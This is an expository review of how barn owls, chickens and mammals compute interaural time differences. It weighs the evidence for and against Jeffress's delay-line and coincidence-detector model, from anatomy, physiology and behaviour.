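The owl can use ITD for azimuth and ILD for elevation because its ears are asymmetric. In an animal with symmetrical ears, both cues mostly indicate azimuth, and a sound directly ahead produces zero ITD and zero ILD whatever its elevation. A barn owl's right ear is more sensitive to high-frequency sounds from above and its left ear to those from below, so raising the source changes the ILD while leaving the ITD nearly constant.

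Payne had some evidence that asymmetry matters for hunting. He failed to train two screech owls and three great horned owls, which have symmetrical ears, to catch prey in total darkness. He easily trained two saw-whet owls, whose skulls are asymmetric. With so few birds, other differences between the species could account for the result.

The asymmetry produces useful level differences only at short wavelengths, so the owls misjudged the elevation of tones below 4 kHz. To locate a mouse in both dimensions from the same frequencies, the owl must also measure the ITD of high-frequency sound. Wagner and colleagues note that owls do this between 5 and 10 kHz, above the range in which mammals can typically use ITD. Konishi's 1973 comparison with people was therefore a poor guide, because people cannot detect the ITD of such high tones.

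If the owl was comparing phase at frequencies around 7 kHz, its brain had to contain neurons with unusually precise timing. A 7 kHz tone repeats every 143 µs. Impulses in a mammalian auditory nerve fibre vary in timing by about that much, which would scatter them across the whole cycle and destroy phase locking. Knudsen calculated in 1980 that barn owls make accurate judgements when the ITD is as small as 4 µs.

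### Two pathways from the ear to the map

The earphone experiments led physiologists to look for where a space-specific neuron gets its sensitivity to time and where it gets its sensitivity to level, working backwards from the map. In 1983 Moiseff and Konishi described neurons lower in the brainstem that respond to differences between the ears, and presented them as precursors of the neurons with restricted receptive fields.

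Each fibre in the auditory nerve carries information about both the timing and the level of a sound, because its impulses phase-lock to the sound and their rate depends on the level. The nerve supplies two clusters of cells on each side of the brainstem, nucleus magnocellularis and nucleus angularis, which are the first relay after the ear. W. E. Sullivan and Konishi recorded from both and reported in 1984 that the two nuclei divide this information. Neurons in nucleus magnocellularis phase-lock well but respond little to changes in level, while those in nucleus angularis respond to level but phase-lock poorly or not at all.

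This showed that the brain separates the two kinds of information, but it might have mixed them again before they reached the map. Terry Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi tested this in the same year by recording from space-specific neurons while inactivating one of the two nuclei at a time.

| | Nucleus magnocellularis | Nucleus angularis |
|---|---|---|
| Phase locking | Strong | Weak or absent |
| Sensitivity to sound level | Low | High |
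| Effect of inactivating it on space-specific neurons | Alters their response to ITD but not to ILD | Alters their response to ILD but not to ITD |

The experiment is persuasive because inactivating one nucleus affected the midbrain neurons' tuning to time and spared their tuning to level, while inactivating the other did the reverse. If inactivation had simply made the neurons less responsive, it should have disturbed their tuning to both cues. The owl's brain must therefore process time and level independently before combining them.

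It also narrowed the search for the timing circuit to nucleus laminaris. Nucleus magnocellularis on each side receives impulses from only one ear, so it cannot measure an ITD. Its axons carry the timing of those impulses to nucleus laminaris, where signals from the two ears meet.

The research was less one-directional than this sequence suggests. *Neuroethology of Acoustic Prey Localization in the Barn Owl* (Konishi, 1983) describes moving freely between behaviour and physiology. Several times, recordings from neurons suggested new behavioural experiments, which in turn suggested new recordings. For example, the map raised the question of which cue sets each coordinate, and the earphone work tested this in both neurons and whole owls. None of these steps required Jeffress's model, whether or not it influenced the researchers.

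### What was still unknown in 1985?

By 1985 the owl group knew which cues the owl used, which nuclei carried each cue away from the ear, and that the midbrain contained a map of auditory space. Konishi seems to have thought that the best discoveries were over. Hermann Wagner and Catherine Carr, both postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory between 1984 and 1988, recall him saying that "the gold is off the owl". They point out that the map was known at that time, but not how the brain computed it.

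The largest gap in knowledge concerned nucleus laminaris. Neurons there would need internal delays to prefer different ITDs, but nobody had shown how the owl's brain produced those delays. Delay lines like those Jeffress had drawn were one possibility.

Another problem was phase ambiguity. At 7 kHz, a neuron that compares phase cannot distinguish an ITD of 50 µs from one of −93 µs, yet a space-specific neuron represents a single region of space. The brain had to combine frequencies somewhere between nucleus laminaris and the map to eliminate the false matches. Takahashi, Wagner and Konishi studied this step in the midbrain in 1986 and 1987.

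Researchers' understanding of the level pathway also had gaps. Nucleus angularis responds to intensity at one ear, so a later stage must compare the two sides. Konishi and two colleagues did not describe a brainstem map of ILD until 1988. It was also unclear how a space-specific neuron combines its two inputs. If it added them, a very favourable ITD could make up for the wrong ILD, and the neuron would respond to sounds outside its patch of space. Later recordings by José Luis Peña and Konishi showed that the neurons roughly multiply the two inputs, so a weak input from either cue keeps the response low.

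## Does the owl's brainstem contain the circuit Jeffress described?

The owl's brainstem largely contains the circuit Jeffress described for the high frequencies that barn owls use in hunting. Axons in the owl's nucleus laminaris act as delay lines, the neurons they contact act as coincidence detectors, and neurons at successive depths respond most strongly to successive ITDs. Wagner and colleagues call the circuit "very close" to Jeffress's model. The match is looser in chickens and at low frequencies. The owl's brain also needs several steps that Jeffress did not describe before it can assign a sound to a single direction.

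### Wiring in the chick

The first anatomical evidence came from chicks. In 1983 S. R. Young and Edwin Rubel traced the axons of individual neurons in nucleus magnocellularis, the relay that preserves the timing of a sound. Each neuron's axon splits in two. One branch goes to the nucleus laminaris on the same side of the brain and the other crosses to the one on the opposite side, so each nucleus laminaris receives signals from both ears.

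The chick's nucleus laminaris is a sheet one cell thick. Its neurons have two tufts of dendrites, the branches that receive input, one pointing up and the other down. In *A circuit for coding interaural time differences in the chick brainstem*, Overholt, Rubel and Hyson (1992) describe axons from the same side contacting the upper dendrites through branches of about equal length. An impulse from that side should therefore reach all the neurons in one frequency band at about the same time. Axons from the opposite side contact the lower dendrites, and their impulses take longer to reach neurons further from the midline, as *Glial Cell Contributions to Auditory Brainstem Development* explains.

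Jeffress drew graded delays on both sides, but the chick has them on only one, which affects the range of directions its neurons cover. According to *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit* (Fischer and Seidl, 2014), neurons near the midline edge of the sheet respond best to sounds from straight ahead, and most of the rest respond best to sounds from the opposite side. The chick therefore needs both sheets to cover the whole range.

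Fischer and Seidl note that these axons also regulate their conduction speed precisely, so the delays don't depend on axon length alone. Overholt and colleagues tested the timing directly in living slices of chick brainstem. They stimulated the axons from each side with electrical pulses and recorded from nucleus laminaris. Responses to pulses from the opposite side came later at positions further from the midline, while responses to pulses from the same side hardly changed. The neurons responded most strongly when the interval between the two pulses made the signals from both sides arrive together. Because the pulses bypassed the ears, the delays must have arisen in the brain.

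### A map in the owl, and the axons behind it

Barn owls use much higher frequencies than chickens, and it was not obvious that a timing circuit could work at those frequencies. Christine Köppl's recordings later showed that the owl's auditory neurons phase-lock up to about 9 kHz. That is at least an octave above the limit in other laboratory animals, according to Singheiser, Gutfreund and Wagner (2012), in *The representation of sound localization cues in the barn owl's inferior colliculus*.

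In 1986 Sullivan and Konishi reported a map of time differences in the owl's nucleus laminaris. As they moved an electrode down through the nucleus, the preferred time difference changed systematically with depth. They recorded the neurophonic, an electrical potential that follows the sound's waveform and comes from many cells and axons at once. Single neurons there are hard to record because their impulses are small and the neurophonic is strong.

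The neurophonic seems to be a fair substitute for recordings from single neurons. *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis* (Palanca-Castan and Köppl, 2015) compared it with impulses recorded at nearly the same place, using ten pairs of recordings from chickens. The preferred phases never differed by more than 0.08 of a cycle. That difference would be only 16 µs at 5 kHz, but the chicken recordings were all at much lower frequencies.

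A map of best ITDs does not show what causes the delays. Carr and Konishi addressed this in a short paper in 1988 and at greater length in *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem* (1990). For the 1990 paper, they traced the axons that supply nucleus laminaris. Axons from the same side enter at the top of the nucleus, and those from the opposite side enter at the bottom. The two sets interleave as they run through it in opposite directions, much as Jeffress had drawn them.

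To measure the delays, Carr and Konishi played tones and recorded impulses from the axons at successive depths in the nucleus. Phase-locked impulses that arrive later also fall later in the tone's cycle, so a gradual shift in phase indicates a gradual change in delay. As the electrode went deeper, impulses from the ear on the same side arrived later and those from the opposite ear arrived earlier. One path therefore lengthened with depth as the other shortened, as in Jeffress's row.

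Carr and Konishi also tested the prediction that a neuron's responses to each ear alone should reveal its best ITD. They measured the point in a tone's cycle at which a neuron fired for each ear, and found that it fired most when the ITD cancelled the difference between those two points. This is the most direct confirmation of Jeffress's model, because one measurement predicts the other and the two share no adjustable quantity.

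The delays could in principle have come from the inner ear. Sound takes longer to excite the parts of the cochlea that respond to low frequencies, so a neuron could get an internal delay if its input from one ear had a slightly lower frequency than its input from the other. Researchers have not found such a mismatch. Carr and Konishi report that the incoming axons in the owl match the frequency of their targets. Palanca-Castan and Köppl found no systematic frequency difference between the inputs from the two ears at 35 recording sites in chickens.

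The model also predicts that a neuron's best ITD should not depend on the frequency of the tone. Singheiser and colleagues describe recordings from the owl's midbrain that largely fit this prediction. The recordings come from the core of the central nucleus of the inferior colliculus, which receives axons directly from nucleus laminaris. When an electrode passes through neurons tuned to different frequencies, they all share one best ITD. It equals their characteristic delay, the part of the internal delay that is a fixed time, and usually coincides with the main peak of the response. Little of the internal delay can therefore be a fixed fraction of a cycle. The shared best ITDs also form a map that covers the owl's whole auditory space, which matches the model's prediction that every direction has neurons tuned to it.

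A tracing experiment by Takahashi and Konishi did not show this continuity between brainstem and midbrain. They injected a tracer at different depths in nucleus laminaris, expecting it to travel to different parts of the midbrain if the map continued there, but the labelling looked the same from every depth. Recordings by Wagner and others did find an equivalent map, running from front to back in the midbrain core, so Singheiser and colleagues think the injections were too large to separate neighbouring parts of the map.

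### How a coincidence detector works

Jeffress pictured one impulse from each ear adding together, but a real neuron in nucleus laminaris receives many impulses from each side. *Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference* (Yamada and Kuba, 2022) explains that no single axon fires on every cycle of a high tone, but enough axons converge on each neuron that its input arrives at the frequency of the tone. The input from each ear should therefore make the neuron's voltage rise and fall with the sound wave.

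If the two inputs are equal, their sum oscillates with an amplitude proportional to |cos(πfδ)|, where f is the frequency of the tone and δ is the difference between the ITD and the neuron's best ITD. For a 5 kHz tone, the oscillation is largest when δ is zero, falls to 71% of that when δ is 50 µs and disappears when δ is 100 µs. The average voltage doesn't change with δ, because the neuron receives the same total input.

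In 2011, Funabiki, Ashida and Konishi published a test of this, using recordings from inside the coincidence detectors of living owls. Tones produced both a steady change in voltage and an oscillation that resembled the sound wave. The size of the oscillation depended on the ITD, but the steady change did not, and the neuron's firing rate followed the oscillation. Earlier recordings had shown only that the neurons fired more at certain ITDs, whereas these showed the inputs combining inside the cell as coincidence detection requires.

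A detector also must not fire when only one ear supplies strong input. In modelling that Yamada and Kuba cite, one ear was less able to fire the neuron alone when the two ears' inputs were on different dendrites. In chick neurons that respond to low frequencies, the synapses from each ear cluster on long, thin dendrites. Inputs arriving together on one dendrite partly cancel one another's effect, so more input from the same ear has less effect than input from the other ear. Neurons tuned to high frequencies have short, thick dendrites and many potassium channels, which end each voltage change quickly enough for the neuron to follow the next cycle.

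The circuit also uses inhibition, which Jeffress left out. In the chick, inhibitory synapses make the effects of excitation smaller and shorter. Louder sounds drive the inhibitory neurons harder, which helps keep their target neurons sensitive to ITD when loud sounds would otherwise overwhelm them. On this account, inhibition controls the strength of the response and doesn't change Jeffress's explanation of the delays.

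### From several possible directions to one

Neurons in nucleus laminaris and the midbrain core each respond to a narrow band of frequencies, so their responses to a complex sound are as ambiguous as their responses to a pure tone. Singheiser and colleagues report that the peaks in the midbrain neurons' responses are all about the same height, so one neuron's activity is not enough to identify the true ITD.

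Suppose a sound has an ITD of 50 µs and contains frequencies of 5 and 8 kHz, which have periods of 200 and 125 µs. For neurons tuned to each frequency, the table gives the ITDs between −200 and 250 µs that would produce the same response as the true one.

| Frequency | Period (µs) | Equivalent ITDs (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kHz | 200 | −150, **50**, 250 |
| 8 kHz | 125 | −200, −75, **50**, 175 |

Only 50 µs appears in both rows. The next ITDs the two frequencies share are −950 and 1050 µs, far beyond what an owl's head can produce. A neuron that added the signals from both frequencies would therefore respond most at 50 µs.

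Adding two frequencies still leaves large false peaks. If each input follows a cosine, their sum at about −190 µs reaches 80% of its value at the true ITD, because the false matches at −150 and −200 µs are close enough to reinforce each other. Including 6.5 kHz reduces that peak to 54%, but the largest remaining peaks reach 72%. A rustling mouse gives the owl many more frequencies to use. Studies of neurons and head turns, which Singheiser and colleagues review, found that a sound must span at least 3 kHz for the owl to locate it unambiguously in azimuth.

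The owl combines information across frequencies in the inferior colliculus. The core of the inferior colliculus projects to the lateral shell on the opposite side of the brain, where neurons are still narrowly tuned to frequency and respond at several ITDs. Shell neurons with different preferred frequencies but the same best ITD then converge on neurons in the external nucleus, which contains the map of space. These space-specific neurons respond to a pure tone at all the equivalent ITDs, but they respond to broadband noise most strongly at one.

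Two other mechanisms help distinguish the true peak from the false ones. Peña and Konishi recorded from inside space-specific neurons and found that the true peak stood out more in the impulses than in the underlying voltage. A neuron fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, so a small difference in voltage can produce a large difference in firing. Inhibition also weakens the false peaks. When Fujita and Konishi blocked it with the drug bicuculline, space-specific neurons responded at the false ITDs as well as the true one.

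The signal also becomes more reliable on its way to the midbrain. Christianson and Peña, cited by Singheiser and colleagues, reported that one presentation of a sound is enough to get a dependable response to ITD in the midbrain core, whereas researchers must average several presentations in nucleus laminaris. An owl often hears only one rustle, so this improvement matters as much as eliminating false matches. Jeffress's array does the initial comparison but does not produce the owl's final estimate of direction.

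### Multiplying time by level

Recordings from inside space-specific neurons provide the evidence that these cells multiply their time and level signals instead of adding them. Peña and Konishi (2001), in *Auditory Spatial Receptive Fields Created by Multiplication*, measured the neurons' voltage while playing sounds with many combinations of ITD and ILD.

To see how much the two operations differ, suppose each cue contributes a signal of 1 when it matches the neuron's preference and 0.2 when it does not.

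| Cues that match | Sum | Share of maximum | Product | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| One | 1.2 | 60% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Neither | 0.4 | 20% | 0.04 | 4% |

The two operations also predict different response curves. If the neuron adds its inputs, changing the ILD should move the whole ITD curve up or down by a fixed amount. If it multiplies them, changing the ILD should stretch or shrink the curve vertically without changing its shape, and the responses to all combinations of ITD and ILD should equal one ITD curve multiplied by one ILD curve.

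Peña and Konishi found that multiplication explained the voltages inside the neurons and addition did not. The result held when experimenters weakened the time signal by making the noise at the two ears less alike. The neurons' impulses fitted multiplication less well, because the firing threshold and other nonlinear processes further sharpened their spatial tuning. The multiplication that Wagner and colleagues describe as nearly perfect therefore occurs in the voltage inside the cell, while the neuron's output is only roughly multiplicative.

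Later recordings suggest that the multiplication begins one step earlier. Fischer and colleagues found that multiplication described the responses of 61% of neurons in the lateral shell, where signals about time and level first meet. *Multiplicative Auditory Spatial Receptive Fields Created by a Hierarchy of Population Codes* presents a model that combines this step with convergence across frequencies. As Singheiser and colleagues explain, the model multiplies the time and level signals within each frequency band, then adds the results across bands. This order is useful because a natural sound can have a different ILD at each frequency, and two sources may dominate different frequencies.

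None of this tests Jeffress's circuit, because the owl could obtain the ITD in a different way and still multiply it by a signal about level.

### Departures from the 1948 drawing

Jeffress drew one row of detectors, but the owl's nucleus laminaris contains many repetitions of it (Carr, Shah and colleagues, 2013, *Maps of ITD in the Nucleus Laminaris of the Barn Owl*). Axons enter from the top and bottom all along the nucleus, so best ITD varies with depth at many positions. Later stages can therefore pool more neurons with similar best ITDs.

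The match with Jeffress's model is weaker at low frequencies. In the owl's midbrain core, some neurons tuned to low frequencies have best ITDs larger than the owl's head can produce. Singheiser and colleagues say the function of these neurons "remains elusive". They tested an alternative theory by Harper and McAlpine, which calculates the most informative set of best ITDs for each frequency and head size, but it explained no more than 20% of the pattern in 251 measurements. The brainstem may fit Jeffress's model better, because Palanca-Castan and Köppl report from a companion study that the owl's nucleus laminaris remains consistent with the model down to several hundred hertz.

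Chickens depart further from the model. Palanca-Castan and Köppl made 124 recordings in the nucleus laminaris of 25 chickens, concentrating on low frequencies. Best ITDs extended beyond 200 µs on either side, which is probably more than the birds' heads can produce. At 22 sites, they split the internal delay into a fixed time and a fixed fraction of a cycle. If axonal delay lines alone produced the delay, that fraction should be zero or a whole cycle, but only three sites came within 0.15 of either value.

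One neuron responded best to tones near 700 Hz and had a fixed delay of 160 µs, which favoured sounds that reached the opposite ear first. An additional shift of 0.46 of a cycle meant that its response actually peaked when sound reached the ear on its own side 519 µs before the other. An anatomist who measured only the length of the axons would have predicted the wrong side. Palanca-Castan and Köppl conclude that chickens have axonal delay lines but that other mechanisms also contribute to their internal delays.

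These data don't show how a chicken's brain uses the neurons' activity. It may rely on the slopes of their response curves instead of the peaks. Fischer and Seidl simulated 1,456 neurons based on published recordings from birds and calculated the smallest change in ITD that each could detect with 75% accuracy. At 1 kHz, using the slope gave about four times better resolution than using the peak, and some simulated neurons could detect a change of 20 µs. Below 500 Hz, the peaks were too broad to separate directions within the chicken's natural range.

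A code that uses slopes can still be a place code. In a version Richard Hyson proposed, each ITD corresponds to the boundary between very active neurons and nearly silent ones. The boundary moves along the array as the sound source moves. Palanca-Castan and Köppl think this modified version of Jeffress's model fits their results above about 500 Hz, where the slopes are spread across the chicken's probable natural range of ITDs.

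Neither Jeffress's place code nor the two-channel code explains the neurons tuned to low frequencies. The two-channel code needs a steep slope near the midline. The steepest part of a cosine curve is a quarter of a period from its peak, or 500 µs at 500 Hz, so the peak would have to be far outside the natural range of ITDs. Fischer and Seidl compared this requirement with recordings from chickens and found that 11 of 12 best ITDs below 600 Hz did not meet it. Palanca-Castan and Köppl likewise found no slopes centred near the midline at the lowest frequencies. Slopes at these frequencies also ran in both directions within the same nucleus, so the total activity on each side of the brain would not reliably indicate the sound's direction.

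Neurons representing the 20° on either side of straight ahead also take up a disproportionate share of the owl's map of space. Wagner and colleagues report that these neurons prefer higher frequencies than neurons representing the sides, which makes sense because high frequencies carry more reliable information about sounds in front. Other work they cite suggests that the owl could estimate direction statistically from the activity of the whole map, rather than from the location of the most active neuron.

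ITD signals also leave the midbrain by a second route, through the thalamus to the forebrain, where neurons respond to broader ranges of frequency, including frequencies below 3 kHz that the space map largely omits. Singheiser and colleagues report that nobody has found a map of auditory space in the forebrain, and they associate this route with coarse localization. Even in an owl, then, the brainstem array feeds more than a place code. Ashida and Carr (2011), in *Sound localization*, argue that across birds, mammals and reptiles the brain encodes ITD in more ways than Jeffress's model allows.

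### What remains untested in the owl?

Behavioural experiments support the owl's space map better than they support the details of the timing circuit. Wagner made small lesions in the maps of three owls, and the location of each lesion predicted the azimuths at which the owl's head turns would fail. This is close to the kind of causal evidence that a circuit explanation needs, but the lesions were several stages beyond nucleus laminaris.

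Researchers have also tested the map by rearing owls with prisms over their eyes. The prisms shift what the owl sees to one side, and after about two months the auditory map shifts to match. Singheiser and colleagues review recordings that show this shift in the external nucleus but a normal map of ITD in the lateral shell. Axons running from the shell to the external nucleus had grown to new places. Experience can therefore change which direction the brain assigns to an ITD, apparently without changing the delay lines that measure the ITD.

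A more direct test of Jeffress's circuit would alter the delays in nucleus laminaris by a known number of microseconds and measure whether the owl's head turns shifted by the corresponding angle. Another would silence only the neurons with one best ITD and check whether the owl could no longer locate sounds from one direction. Drugs and lesions are too crude for this because the relevant axons interleave within a small space. Researchers would need to control chosen cells with light or edit their genes, and Wagner and colleagues list developing such tools for owls as future work.

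The same tools could help explain how the owl's neurons work so fast. Wagner and colleagues estimate that processing ITDs with a resolution of 10 µs requires a very brief impulse with a steep rise, and the standard sodium and potassium channels seem too slow to produce one. They propose comparing the owl's genes with those of less specialized birds to look for unusual channels or synaptic components.

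Some of this work is already possible in chickens. *Avian Adeno-Associated Virus Vector Efficiently Transduces Neurons in the Embryonic and Post-Embryonic* describes a virus that can deliver genes to the neurons of the chick's timing circuit. In 2015 Palanca-Castan and Köppl found no measurements of how well chickens locate sounds at any frequency, but Yamada and Kuba have since cited work showing that chickens locate sounds very well. A causal test may therefore be easier in the chicken than in the owl, although the chicken's circuit is less like the one Jeffress drew.

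## Do mammals have the same circuit?

Until about 2000, the evidence from mammals mostly seemed to favour Jeffress's model. Physiologists had found neurons in dogs and cats that behaved like coincidence detectors, and anatomists had found axons in cats that branched like delay lines. This began to change in 2001, when recordings from several hundred neurons in guinea pigs showed a pattern of best ITDs that the model does not predict. Later work has supported coincidence detection in the mammalian MSO, but little evidence remains that axonal delay lines create a map of best ITDs.

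### Early support from dogs and cats

Joris and van der Heijden date the first recordings of single ITD-sensitive neurons to 1966, in the inferior colliculus. Those neurons receive signals that other nuclei have already compared, so the recordings could not show how the comparison works. In *Response of binaural neurons of dog superior olivary complex*, Goldberg and Brown (1969) recorded closer to where the comparison happens, in the cluster of brainstem nuclei that includes the MSO.

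They tested the prediction that a neuron's best ITD, the one at which it fires most, can be worked out from its responses to sound in each ear alone. The phase difference between a neuron's responses to a tone at each ear matched its best ITD, as Carr and Konishi later found in the owl. The match supports coincidence detection, but it does not show what delays the signal from one ear.

Tom Yin and J. C. K. Chan recorded from the cat's MSO in 1990. They compared responses to one ear and to both, as Goldberg and Brown had, but also used noise and tones of fluctuating loudness. To look for a map, they combined recordings from different cats and found that a neuron's best ITD correlated with its position between the front and back of the MSO. Neurons near the front tended to prefer ITDs around zero, and those further back preferred sounds that reached the opposite ear first. This was only weak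 support for Jeffress's prediction that the neurons lie in order, because the trend came from combining animals. In the owl, best ITD had changed step by step as one electrode moved through the nucleus.

Smith, Joris and Yin (1993), in *Projections of physiologically characterized spherical bushy cell axons from the cochlear nucleus*, looked for the delay lines. They recorded from single axons in the cat's brainstem, then filled each one with a marker to show its branches. Axons that crossed to the opposite MSO had the branching pattern of a delay line running from front to back, but axons to the MSO on the same side did not. The direction of the delays matched Yin and Chan's map. Neurons at the back receive the opposite ear's signal latest, so a sound must reach that ear first for the two signals to coincide.

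In *Axons from Anteroventral Cochlear Nucleus that Terminate in Medial Superior Olive*, a second group, Beckius, Batra and Oliver (1999), injected a tracer into the cochlear nucleus of cats and reconstructed the axons in three dimensions. Their results were similar, except that some axons on the same side as the injection lengthened in the opposite direction, as Jeffress had drawn.

The cat seemed to have every part of the circuit, but the evidence for its delay lines was weaker than the evidence for the owl's. Carr and Konishi had measured when impulses arrived at successive depths in the owl's nucleus laminaris, while anatomists studying the cat had measured only the shape and length of axons. Physics Today quoted Steven Colburn, a hearing researcher at Boston University, who said in 2002 that there was no proof that conduction delays were the sole or even the main basis of the recordings.

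### A bat with a very small head

MSO neurons can be sensitive to ITDs even in an animal that could hardly use ITDs to locate a sound. *Sensitivity to Interaural Time Differences in the Medial Superior Olive* (Grothe and Park, 1998) describes recordings from six Mexican free-tailed bats, whose heads produce ITDs of no more than about 30 µs. The bats' neurons respond to frequencies too high for phase locking, so Grothe and Park used tones whose loudness rose and fell up to a few hundred times a second, slowly enough for the neurons to phase-lock to the changes in loudness.

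Grothe and Park tested 51 MSO neurons that received signals from both ears. Most responded to ITD much as a cat's neurons do, with firing that peaked and fell as the delay changed. To see whether a bat could use this sensitivity, they measured how far the ITD had to move from a neuron's peak before its firing dropped by a quarter. Only six of the 38 neurons in this analysis needed a change of less than 200 µs, and none was sensitive enough for the range of ITDs that a bat's head produces.

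Grothe and Park concluded that ITD sensitivity in these bats is a by-product of a circuit that analyses how sounds change over time. They acknowledged that the fluctuating tones may have made the neurons look less sensitive than they are. The gap is large, though. Their result makes ITD-sensitive neurons weaker evidence of a circuit for localization. It also fits Grothe and Pecka's later argument that mammals adapted an older circuit when they began to use ITDs.

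### Best ITDs in guinea pigs

In recordings from larger mammals, average best ITDs on each side of the brain were around 200 to 300 µs, with the opposite ear leading, and hardly varied with head size. This is puzzling if each neuron represents the direction that excites it most, because many neurons in animals with small heads would then be tuned to ITDs larger than their heads can produce.

In a 2001 study, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer recorded from 520 neurons in the left inferior colliculus of anaesthetized guinea pigs, using 133 animals over three years. They first found each neuron's preferred frequency, the tone to which it was most sensitive. They then played identical bursts of noise to both ears, with 51 different delays between the ears, and noted which delay made the neuron fire most.

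Of the 520 neurons, 432 fired most when the noise reached the opposite ear first. Their best ITDs were mostly between about 150 and 300 µs, and few were close to zero. Best ITD also depended on preferred frequency. Neurons tuned to low frequencies had long best ITDs and those tuned to high frequencies had short ones, so the average was a nearly constant fraction of a cycle. That fraction is about one eighth, which gives these values:

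| Neuron's preferred frequency (Hz) | Period (µs) | One eighth of a period (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 1,400 | 714 | 89 |

Most later versions of Jeffress's model give every frequency band detectors for the whole range of directions. The guinea pig's neurons did not fit that arrangement. In the lowest bands, their best ITDs were spread widely, and most were longer than any the animal's head could produce. In the highest bands, they covered a narrower range.

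The neurons still carried information about direction. Their firing changed fastest at ITDs near zero, which correspond to sounds near the midline. A cosine curve that peaks one eighth of a cycle from zero has 71% of its maximum slope at zero. Of the 432 neurons, 80% had curves that were steeper on the side facing zero. McAlpine and his colleagues therefore proposed that guinea pigs compare the total activity on the two sides of the brain, as in the two-channel code.

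### How much of Jeffress's model does this contradict?

The guinea pig results are stronger evidence against a place code for direction than against delay lines. Jeffress did not require every frequency band to have the same range of best ITDs. A brain could have long delay lines in its low-frequency rows and short ones in its high-frequency rows, and each neuron would still work as he described. Joris and van der Heijden say that axonal delay lines do not predict the relationship between best ITD and preferred frequency, but may be consistent with it. McAlpine and his colleagues continued to treat MSO neurons as coincidence detectors.

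The claim that most best ITDs lie outside the physiological range depends on how wide that range is. The 2001 study took the guinea pig's largest ITD to be about 150 µs on either side, while *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* gives 245 to 330 µs, depending on the sound's frequency. A best ITD of one eighth of a period exceeds a 150 µs limit in every neuron tuned below about 830 Hz, but exceeds a 300 µs limit only in neurons tuned below about 420 Hz. A typical neuron tuned to 500 Hz, with a best ITD of 250 µs, is well outside the first limit and inside the second. The relationship between best ITD and frequency does not depend on the estimate, so that finding is more secure.

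The recordings also came from the midbrain, so processing after the MSO could have changed the pattern. Recordings from the gerbil's MSO made this less likely. Physics Today reported in 2002 that Grothe, McAlpine and colleagues had found 20 MSO neurons that responded strongly to ITD. Their best ITDs were again about one eighth of a period, and most were outside the range a gerbil's head can produce. One neuron, tested with a tone near 1,000 Hz, fired most at an ITD of 200 µs, although the maximum is 130 µs.

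Joris and van der Heijden cite several later studies that found best ITDs limited by preferred frequency, including a 2008 study of gerbils by Pecka and colleagues. They cite similar results from cats and chinchillas. In their account, best ITDs extend up to roughly half a period of the preferred frequency, which is 1,000 µs at 500 Hz and 500 µs at 1,000 Hz. This is an upper limit, and the typical value in small mammals is one eighth of a period.

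### Are larger mammals different?

Supporters of Jeffress's model replied that guinea pigs and gerbils were the wrong animals to judge it by. Shigeyuki Kuwada of the University of Connecticut Health Center told Physics Today that best ITDs fall within the physiological range in most other mammals, particularly those with larger heads, which might be expected to make better use of ITDs. McAlpine answered that most of the studies behind this claim had not examined how best ITD varied with preferred frequency, especially at the low frequencies where ITDs matter most.

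Both could be right. If best ITD were one eighth of a period in every species, a larger head could produce the best ITDs of more neurons, even with the same circuit. The table shows the preferred frequency below which, under that rule, a typical best ITD would exceed what the head can produce.

| Animal | Largest ITD on one side (µs) | Typical best ITD is out of range below (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbil | 130 | 960 |
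| Guinea pig | 300 | 420 |
| Cat | 350 | 360 |
| Macaque | 400 | 310 |
| Human | 646 | 190 |

Finding best ITDs within a cat's physiological range therefore does not show that the cat has a Jeffress array. A better test is whether each frequency band has neurons for all directions. By this test, cats come closer to the model than guinea pigs do. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* notes that best ITDs in the cat's MSO, expressed as fractions of a cycle, are spread more continuously than in small mammals, with a larger share near zero. But the half-period limit also applies to cats. It is 333 µs at 1,500 Hz, slightly less than the cat's largest ITD, and almost three times that ITD at 500 Hz.

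Nobody had measured this distribution in humans when *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* appeared. That matters because Jeffress was trying to explain human hearing, and human heads are larger than those of the usual laboratory animals.

Neurons with best ITDs that no single source could produce may still help an animal hear a faint sound in noise, a task that relies on mismatches between the sounds at the two ears. Joris and van der Heijden point out that neurons are most sensitive to a mismatch when the ITD is near their peak, and less sensitive on the slope, where they respond most to a change in direction. A neuron with a best ITD of 500 µs might therefore help a guinea pig detect sounds even if it contributed little to locating them.

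### Changing the tone for a single neuron

McAlpine and his colleagues compared neurons tuned to different frequencies. A stricter test of delay lines is to change the frequency of the tone, f, while recording from one neuron. This separates the neuron's characteristic phase (CP, a fixed fraction of a cycle) from its characteristic delay (CD, a fixed time):

Best ITD = CP/f + CD

Suppose a neuron has a CP of 0.125 cycle and a CD of 50 µs.

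| Tone (Hz) | CP/f (µs) | CD (µs) | Best ITD (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 50 | 175 |

A neuron that owed its whole 300 µs delay to an axon would prefer 300 µs at both frequencies.

Physiologists find the two quantities by plotting a neuron's best ITD as a fraction of the tone's cycle. Multiplying the equation by f gives

Best phase = CP + CD × f

Best phase plotted against frequency is a straight line with slope CD and a value of CP at zero frequency. In the example, best phase is 0.15 cycle at 500 Hz and 0.175 cycle at 1,000 Hz. For a neuron with only an axonal delay, the line would pass through zero.

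The formula describes many recordings from mammals fairly well. *Frequency-Invariant Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Mammals* analyses recordings from 41 gerbils, made in a nucleus one stage beyond the MSO, and reports that best phase changes approximately linearly with frequency. But a straight line is evidence for delay lines only if it also passes through zero.

Benichoux and colleagues give a clear example of a neuron that does not fit a pure delay line. It was in a cat's inferior colliculus and had a best ITD of 345 µs for a 600 Hz tone, but only 158 µs at 900 Hz. The ITD that it had preferred at 600 Hz barely excited it at 900 Hz. Putting these two values into the formula gives a CP of 0.34 cycle and a CD of −216 µs. The fixed delay on its own would therefore favour sounds from the wrong side. (Any two points fit a straight line, so this calculation shows the size of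 the departure but does not test the formula.)

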